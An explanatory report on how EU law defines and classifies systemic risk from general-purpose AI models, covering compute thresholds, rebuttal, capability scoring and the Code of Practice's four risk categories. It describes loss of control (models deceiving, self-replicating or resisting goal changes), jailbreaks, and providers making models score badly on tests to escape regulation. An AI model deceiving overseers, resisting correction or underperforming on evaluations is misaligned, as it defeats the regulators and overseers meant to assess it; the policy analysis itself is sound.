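# How regulation defines systemic risk from frontier AI models and ranks it by severity

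## What regulators mean by systemic risk from AI models

In European Union law, systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build into chatbots, coding assistants and other products. The term comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, every provider (the company that puts a model on the market under its own name) must keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, and most must document the model. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

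Systemic risk applies to models, whatever product they end up in. It is separate from the Act's four levels of risk, which sort AI systems, meaning finished tools with some use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists these levels as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Social scoring is unacceptable, so the Act bans it, and CV-sorting software for recruitment is high-risk. A model with systemic risk can be part of a product that the Act treats as minimal risk.

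The Act states the duties for these models only briefly, so independent experts drafted a fuller version, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool with three chapters, of which only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that Meta had announced it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way.

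The legal duties began on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, offered to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

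### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(2) of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk by two things taken together: how likely a harm is to occur and how severe it would be. The Act gives no formula for combining them, so an assessor could rate a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen and a modest harm that happens every day as similar risks or very different ones, depending on how they weigh the two parts. A claim that one risk is "more severe" than another may therefore mean either that its worst outcome is worse or that its combination of probability and severity is larger.

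Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of applications. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models on record. The standard is relative, with no list of dangerous skills or fixed level of performance, so it rises whenever a better model appears. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the legislators' reasoning that systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities", and that the full range of a model's capabilities may only become clear once it is on the market.

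Article 3(65) then combines these parts into a definition of systemic risk. The definition has three clauses, and each has caused problems. The closest reading is *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), by the legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Lilian Edwards and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. They think the definition is too narrow, and their objections are a good guide to what it covers.

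The clause **"specific to the high-impact capabilities"** is the hardest to interpret, because "specific" can mean at least three things. One reading is that the whole category of harm must be new with the most advanced models. That would defeat the purpose, since older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation, and almost nothing would count as systemic. Another, much looser reading is that the risk only has to come from some capability that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models have it too. Ordinary text generation would qualify as such a capability, so the clause would cover risks such as large-scale discrimination or false information.

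Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition of this kind, but they conclude that the law supports an intermediate reading, under which the *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. This reading fits Article 3(2), where risk is a matter of degree, and a recital that describes systemic risks as growing with capability. It also fits the Commission's guidelines, which do not treat generic generative techniques as high-impact capabilities.

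Their example is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, materials, attacks or accidents. An older model and a new one may both be able to answer questions about pathogens. Whether the new model's risk is systemic depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance on a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The risk is systemic if the new model gives an attacker much more uplift than the old one, but not if the two give about the same, even if the danger is high in absolute terms.

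That last consequence is troubling, as the authors stress. Image models well behind the frontier have produced sexualised fakes of real people on a large scale, a serious harm that this clause leaves out. The authors add that a model at the frontier this year could cease to be "most advanced" next year and lose its classification, even though its users and its dangers have stayed the same. This seems right on the text of the Act, but the problem is smaller in practice because the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. An ageing model above that threshold keeps the presumption unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts the provider's arguments against the presumption.

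The Act lets a risk qualify as **"having a significant impact on the Union market"** because of the model's reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The words "reasonably foreseeable" matter because most of the harms that regulators worry about here have not happened, and a provider must assess them before they do.

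The reference to the market is odd in a sentence about public health and fundamental rights. It probably comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. A narrow reading of the reference would confine systemic risk to harms with commercial effects. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broad reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, though they concede that the wording does not settle the matter. The Commission's public statements tend to support the broad reading. Help Net Security reported that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's list of large-scale harms that providers must address included threats to fundamental rights, with no suggestion that the threats had to be economic.

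**"Propagated at scale across the value chain".** The value chain runs from the provider of a model to the companies that build products on it, and then to the people who use those products. If a model has a flaw, every product built on it may inherit the flaw. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias, which could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. The clause fits weapons less neatly, because an attack with a pathogen does not spread through software products. The capability to assist one presumably does, since any application that passes along the model's answers without further checks can give the same help as the model.

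### The same words in finance, platform law and science

Systemic risk has a different meaning in the AI Act than in finance, where the term is oldest. In finance, it is the danger that a whole system breaks down, rather than one of its parts. The standard example is a bank run in which the failure of one local bank brings down others. After the 2008 crisis, the EU defined it in law as a risk of disruption to the financial system with potentially serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The danger comes from the connections between institutions, so a bank that could fail without hurting anyone else poses no systemic risk, however badly it is run.

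The AI Act instead locates the source of systemic risk in the capabilities of a single model. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a break with decades of research that traced systemic risk to interactions within a system. They propose adding risks that arise between models, such as many companies relying on similar models that fail in the same way at the same time. Their point about the word "systemic" is hard to dispute, but whether the law is at fault depends on its purpose. Legislators who mainly want the developers of the strongest models to test them for dangerous abilities can require this while using the term in a different sense, though doing so causes some confusion.

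The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists systemic risks without defining the term. The list covers illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, effects on civic discourse, elections and public security, and effects in areas such as gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. The Act's duties on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The listed risks don't depend on how advanced the technology is or require an effect on the market.

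The difference affects which rules apply. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X, the Commission opened a formal investigation into the platform over its AI tool Grok under the Digital Services Act. Legislators added a ban to the AI Act on AI systems that generate such images without consent, which applies from December 2026. The ban is part of the four-level scheme for AI systems, not the rules about systemic risk from models.

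The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, departs furthest from the AI Act's usage. In its 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They reserve "systemic" for risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society as it spreads, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is nearly the reverse of Article 3(65), under which a systemic risk must be specific to a model's capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note the difference in a footnote and again in the glossary.

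| Risk | In the EU Code of Practice | In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Systemic (as part of CBRN) | Malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | Systemic | Malicious use |
| Manipulation | Systemic | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Systemic | Malfunction |
| Labour market disruption | Not among the four named risks | Systemic |
| Loss of human autonomy | Not among the four named risks | Systemic |

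The two documents differ on every row of the table, though they disagree little about the facts. Bengio and colleagues treat biological misuse as a serious concern, and they define risk as probability combined with severity, in almost the same words as the Act. But the scientific report uses "systemic risks" for problems such as effects on jobs, while the Act uses the term for dangers such as weapons. Applying the report's findings about "systemic risks" to a provider's duties under the Act would therefore confuse two different kinds of risk.

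### Coverage, harms and severity

Even within the AI Act, the phrase "a model with systemic risk" tends to conflate three separate questions: whether the law covers a given model, which harms the provider must assess, and how severe each harm is. The answers come from different instruments, and one answer tells you little about the others.

Article 51 of the Act and an annex of criteria determine which models are covered. A model usually qualifies because of the amount of computation used to train it, which the company may know before anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities. The Commission can therefore classify a model as posing systemic risk without having found that it can help build a weapon. In July 2025, CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class, although their abilities are quite different.

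The Act specifies only in general terms which harms a provider must assess, through the list of protected interests in Article 3(65) and the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code names four specific risks that every signatory must consider (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and requires signatories to look for others. A signatory must assess CBRN risk even if its model turns out to be poor at chemistry.

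The Act contains no scale for severity, and the provider is the first to judge how severe each harm is. Under the Code, providers estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the result with tiers they have defined in advance, and they must justify to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable. CSET points out that providers choose how much risk to accept, but that having to set the tiers in advance makes it harder to loosen them as a release date approaches. Each category of risk has its own tiers. The Code does not rank the four named risks against one another, so a high tier for cyber offence and a high tier for CBRN do not necessarily represent the same amount of harm.

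Hacker and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the Act's drafting, which defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models and so suggests that less advanced models cannot pose it. They propose that the law first define the risk and then state, as an explicit policy choice, which models are subject to the duties. Lawmakers have good reasons to keep that group small, such as sparing smaller companies and concentrating enforcement where it matters most, and they can do so without claiming that other models are safe. This seems the better way to write the law, although it would not necessarily change which companies the AI Office supervises.

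The evidence for a severity estimate comes largely from tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful capabilities or weak safeguards. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A model that can give a great deal of uplift may still pose a modest risk while its safeguards hold, but if a jailbreak that takes little effort defeats them, the provider can no longer count on them to reduce the risk.

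## How a model comes to be classified as posing systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Neither condition refers to weapons, cyberattacks or any other kind of harm, or requires anyone to have jailbroken the model.

In practice, classification depends mainly on the Act's presumption about training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, the presumption still applies to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs on decimal numbers. The presumption takes the place of a proper capability test. Article 51 calls for an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools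 and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but it does not name any.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave the choice of tools to later delegated acts, which are secondary laws the Commission can adopt itself. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act but do not bind providers. Until the Commission adopts a delegated act, a provider must notify it only if the provider's model crosses 10^25 FLOP or if the provider heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

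The threshold has not changed since the Act became law in 2024, despite pressure to change it. The news service MLex reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on plans to update it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

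The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of "targeted amendments" that took effect in July, did not change the threshold. The Commission can still change it by delegated act at any time.

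### Estimating the compute

The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. A provider can start from its hardware and multiply the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak operations per second of each chip, and the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. Or it can start from the model. For most large language models that use all their parameters on every token, a good approximation is:

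compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to correct it.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

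This is above the threshold. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%, but even the bottom of that range is about 1.3 × 10^25, so the provider would have to notify the Commission. The model would have crossed the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training. The full run would take about six weeks on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples.

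Besides the main training run, providers must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out model evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments. When they use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, they can also leave out the compute that went into the parent. This exclusion seems hard to reconcile with the purpose of the threshold, since a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability with only a fraction of the recorded compute.

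### Notification and rebuttal

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The duty to notify can therefore arise before the model is trained.

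A provider whose estimate is below the compute threshold must keep counting the compute it spends on the model. The European Commission treats everything the same company does to a model after the start of the main training run, including updates after release, as part of one lifecycle. A model that launches at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be classified as posing systemic risk a year later because of further training. A notification triggered by compute must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

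When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, whatever its training compute. The provider carries the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, data and training methods. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time and considers how far it exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A provider has a reasonable case if it used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and got a mediocre model, but it would need remarkable evidence at ten times the threshold.

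The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

A provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission holds that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks after mitigation, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. Even if a provider showed that its filters stop every known jailbreak, its model would remain in the class. Nor does a model well below the threshold enter the class automatically because someone jailbreaks it. Disregarding safeguards makes sense if classification only decides who has to do a risk assessment, because a provider that could avoid classification by citing its safeguards would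 never have to show that they work. But the Commission's position leaves little room for an argument that Article 52 seems to allow, that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. If a provider fails to notify it of a model, the Commission may designate that model once it finds out. The provider's duties then date from when the model first met the condition, and the provider risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

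The other kind of designation is for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, and it must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Besides compute, these include the type of a model's inputs and outputs, with biological sequences as a listed example. Annex XIII is also the part of the Act under which evidence about benchmarks and the number of users can count. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation.

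Article 52 lets the provider of a model designated under Annex XIII ask the Commission for a reassessment once six months have passed, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that arose since the decision. The article offers no matching procedure to a provider whose model entered the class through the compute presumption and later fell behind the frontier. That provider makes its arguments against classification when it notifies the Commission. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

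### Modified models

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the further training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example above, the threshold is a third of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to further training on 5 trillion tokens. A company that does not know and cannot estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk.

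If a modification to a systemic-risk model meets this test, the modified model is also classified as posing systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and mitigate risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. It admits that few modifications currently come close to meeting the test.

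Using a fraction is sensible because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would fall hardest on people who modify large models. But the amount of training is a poor guide to some of the changes that matter most for safety. Training an openly available model to stop refusing harmful requests may take very little compute. Such a change could significantly alter the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test, yet fall far below its numerical threshold. Judging by its title, one of the studies described below would look at changes in a model's behaviour instead.

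### Objections to compute, and the replies

The basic objection to the threshold is that it measures the compute used to train a model, although the law is concerned with the model's capabilities. A developer with better data or a more efficient design can build a more capable model with the same amount of compute. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient model below the threshold may therefore be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

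The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, but defends it as convenient. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The estimate is also available before training, when capability cannot yet be tested. Exceeding the Act's compute threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can rebut, and the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold. In principle, these two corrections address the weakness of the proxy, but both require the Commission to have a good way to measure capability, which the Act does not specify.

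Another complaint is that the threshold is too low. As training budgets grow, models that nobody would call the most advanced will pass 10^25, and the class will include many models from companies that have little to do with frontier risks. Raising the threshold would fix this but worsen the first problem, because more of the efficient and capable models would fall below it. Governments that want to ease the burden on local firms have a reason to prefer a higher threshold. For safety, raising it seems acceptable only if a working capability test catches the capable models that the threshold misses.

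### Scoring capability and counting users

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models. The studies are advice and do not represent the Commission's position. One covers training compute, another safety benchmarks, and two propose alternatives to compute in some detail.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose giving each model a single capability score based on several benchmarks. They demonstrate this on 33 models with four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), MATH-level-5 (hard competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

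The method is principal components analysis, a standard way of compressing a table with many columns into a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between the rows. It works as follows:

1. Put the models in rows and the benchmarks in columns. Subtract each column's average and divide by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results doesn't dominate.
2. Find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, and the authors interpret it as general capability. It accounts for 69% of the variation in their table, and the next component accounts for 18%.
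3. Convert the weights back to the original scales, so that anyone can calculate the score of a new model from its results.

A model's score is 2.60 times its MMLU-Pro result, plus 3.27 times its GPQA-diamond result, plus 2.30 times its MATH-level-5 result, plus 1.98 times its HumanEval result, minus 5.25. Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1.

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the calculation is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The paper uses this as an illustrative cut-off.

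| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (cut-off) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |

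Nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B, in the last row, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the legal threshold. Yet the model scores clearly below GPT-4o on the capability score. A provider in this position could use such a score to support a rebuttal, though scoring below GPT-4o on four tests would not prove that its model lacked high-impact capabilities.

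The formula does not determine where the cut-off should be, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk. They arbitrarily chose GPT-4o as the reference model as of February 2025, and wrote that by July a more realistic reference would be OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. If the cut-off were at o1-preview, the closest model to o1 in the table, only two of the 33 models would qualify.

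Their numbers are also rough, as they acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, comes third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, beats GPT-4o on hard mathematics by 0.733 to 0.476, which is difficult to believe. They filled a few gaps in the table with estimates, and this score may be one of them. The ranking as a whole is fairly stable: when they removed any one benchmark, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the old one, where 1 means an identical order. But a legal threshold depends most on the positions of the few models near it, such as Mistral Large, which missed the cut-off by 0.05, and a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that those positions are stable.

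In actual use, the proposal would add tests of longer programming and machine-learning tasks, and everything would be updated every six months as models outgrow the benchmarks. To save money, a provider would start with MMLU-Pro and could stop testing if its model scored below a set threshold, for example 65%.

A provider that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model score badly on tests. It could train the model to fail, or put little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. The paper argues that low published scores would put off customers, that statistical analysis or whistleblowers might reveal tampering, and that the regulator's own result should prevail if it gets a much better score with the same method. The argument about customers is less convincing if a company can report one set of results to the regulator and advertise another,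 so the regulator's ability to repeat the tests seems essential.

The other proposal would classify models partly by their reach, which *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines as the number of people who interact directly with a model, through a chat interface or connected software. Providers above a certain size would report user figures, and a high enough figure would count towards classification. The aim is to catch risks such as bias, which become serious when a model is widely used even if its capabilities are ordinary.

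Designating models by their number of users would partly answer the objection of Hacker and colleagues that the Act overlooks harmful models behind the frontier. The legal basis is the word "impact" in Article 51, which allows designation for an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a designation based on users alone would probably face a legal challenge. Counting users would also miss a model that a few specialists could use to cause great harm.

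### ESM3: dangerous knowledge, doubtful generality

ESM3 is a model of this kind. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it can fill in the rest, which lets researchers design proteins that do not exist in nature. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest version, but ESM3's developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger two only through an online service with safety filters.

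Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps from intending a biological attack to releasing a pathogen. They judged that the model could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. This judgement is subjective, because they relied on the model's documentation and did not measure how much the model would help an attacker. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Still, the Act clearly addresses this concern, since a recital on systemic risk refers to lower barriers to weapons development.

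Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether ESM3 is one. The Act requires "significant generality" and a "wide range of distinct tasks" but does not specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. One recital supports including ESM3, because it suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general. But the next recital's examples are text, audio, images and video.

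The European Commission largely excludes biological models from the general-purpose category. Its indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. It explains that language gives a model a wider range of capabilities than any other type of output. It excludes models for chess, weather patterns and physical systems if they can perform only a narrow set of tasks, even if they were trained with 10^24 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the biological model ESM3 does not meet the criterion because it does not generate human language.

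They may understate the problem. They give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's minimum. But applying the approximation above to the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report for that version gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the minimum. The larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that anyone can download without filters fails the compute criterion as well as the language criterion.

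This affects the choice of remedy. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Annex XIII, which would fit the annex's reference to biological sequences. They prefer to combine this with new guidelines that drop or loosen the language criterion. If the lower compute estimate is right, the new guidelines would also have to address the 10^23 minimum, or the Commission would have to rely on its existing exception for models that do not meet the criterion but are still general. The benchmark score would not help, because ESM3 cannot answer multiple-choice questions in English.

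The paper also proposes amending the AI Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would be slow, but it is the only change to the Act the paper proposes that doesn't depend on interpreting "general" broadly enough to cover a specialised model. Alternatively, the EU could regulate such models through its export controls on dual-use goods or its planned biotechnology law. For now, a model can raise one of the most serious concerns in the Code of Practice without being classified as posing systemic risk.

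## How the EU Code of Practice arrives at its four harm categories

Providers of models covered by the AI Act's systemic-risk rules have to work out which harms to assess. For companies that have signed the Code, most of the answer is in Appendix 1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The appendix covers types of risk, the nature of systemic risks, their sources, and four "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The chapter presents these four as following from the rest of the appendix and from international approaches to AI risk. But the appendix doesn't explain how they follow, so a reader can't tell from it why manipulation is on the list and discrimination is not. The earlier drafts include more of the reasoning.

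### Types, characteristics and sources of risk

The five types in Appendix 1.1, taken from Article 3(65), are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They overlap, since a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals falls under at least three of them. The appendix adds examples that providers must draw on, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Almost any serious harm seems to fit at least one of the five types, so they do little to limit which risks count.

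The narrowing starts in Appendix 1.2, with three essential characteristics that repeat the clauses of the Act's definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread across the value chain. Six contributing characteristics inform the judgement, but a systemic risk doesn't need to have them:

- Capability-dependent: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may first appear at the frontier.
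- Reach-dependent: the risk grows with the model's reach.
- High velocity: the harm can arrive faster than anyone can contain it.
- Compounding or cascading: the harm can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Difficult or impossible to reverse: repair would take extraordinary effort, money or time, if it is possible at all.
- Asymmetric impact: a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

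Several of these, such as irreversibility, also affect how severe a harm is, although the appendix gives them no weights. Capability-dependence is a weaker condition than the essential requirement about high-impact capabilities. For example, phishing emails may become more convincing with each generation of models without the risk being specific to the most advanced ones.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk in three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as operating autonomously or finding ways around human oversight. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving people or making things up. The third group covers affordances and other facts about a model's release and surroundings, including the tools it can use, the number of its users and how easily someone can remove its guardrails.

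Whether a capability does harm can depend on how the model tends to behave and where it is deployed. A model that can write persuasive falsehoods poses little risk of mass manipulation if it rarely writes them and is used only within a single company. The risk is much greater if the model tends to deceive and exchanges messages with millions of people. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) adds a clarification that capabilities are not risks in themselves, and notes that many of the capabilities it lists are also important for beneficial uses.

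### What the four specified risks cover

The **CBRN** category covers accidents as well as attacks. A model meets the definition if it can significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design and acquisition to release and use.

The barriers test is about how many people could carry out an attack. A model would meet it by guiding someone with little training through the production of a known pathogen, even if the result were no worse than what a specialist could already make. The impact test is about how much damage an attack could do. A model that helped an experienced weapons team make a pathogen more contagious would meet this test even if it didn't increase the number of potential attackers. A provider that tested its model only on novices could miss this second danger.

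Appendix 1 sets no numerical threshold for either test, and it doesn't specify how large a change is "significant" or what to compare it with. The two tests are also not exhaustive, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list. This matters for accidents because the barriers test refers only to malicious actors, so it would not fit a legitimate laboratory that makes a dangerous mistake by following a model's advice. The category excludes conventional explosives and firearms, however many people they might kill.

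**Cyber offence** uses the same two tests for "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. The examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation (writing code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), operational use and attack scaling. Read literally, the definition leaves out large but crude attacks, such as mass phishing with ordinary emails. It also leaves out harm without an attacker, such as system failures at thousands of companies that installed insecure code written by a model.

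**Loss of control** means humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and a model creating or improving AI on its own. The March 2025 draft's definition concerned autonomous models and required a possible large-scale threat or the realisation of another systemic risk. The final wording drops this requirement, so a trivial failure to obey instructions could seem to qualify. The Code's recitals deal with this by having signatories interpret Appendix 1, in cases of doubt, in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk and the probability and severity of harm.

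The definition doesn't cover people who keep control of a model and misuse it. It also doesn't easily cover a gradual handover in which institutions could still switch a model off but have come to depend on it too much to do so.

**Harmful manipulation** is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It works through persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over many turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. The word "strategic" seems to exclude honest mistakes, so a chatbot that gives millions of people false medical information because it is unreliable would not fit. A user's emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably not fit either, unless it was part of an effort aimed at a large population. Both could still count as risks to public health,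 but only if the provider decides they are systemic.

### The two tracks, with discrimination as a test case

Measure 2.1 separates the risks that a provider must always assess from those it must first find to be systemic. The four specified risks are always on the list, whatever the model. For any other risk, the provider follows a structured process:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and be systemic, based on the five types. It must take into account general research, information about this and similar models, incidents and near misses, and anything relevant it hears from the AI Office, the scientific panel or bodies the AI Office has endorsed.
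2. It analyses the characteristics of each risk, such as its nature and sources.
3. It decides, on the basis of that analysis, which of the risks are systemic.

The Code requires the full assessment, at a minimum, before a model goes on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), providers go through the process for each major decision, including a large training run. A sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls the four specified risks the "primary risk categories" and would commit a company to identifying any additional ones.

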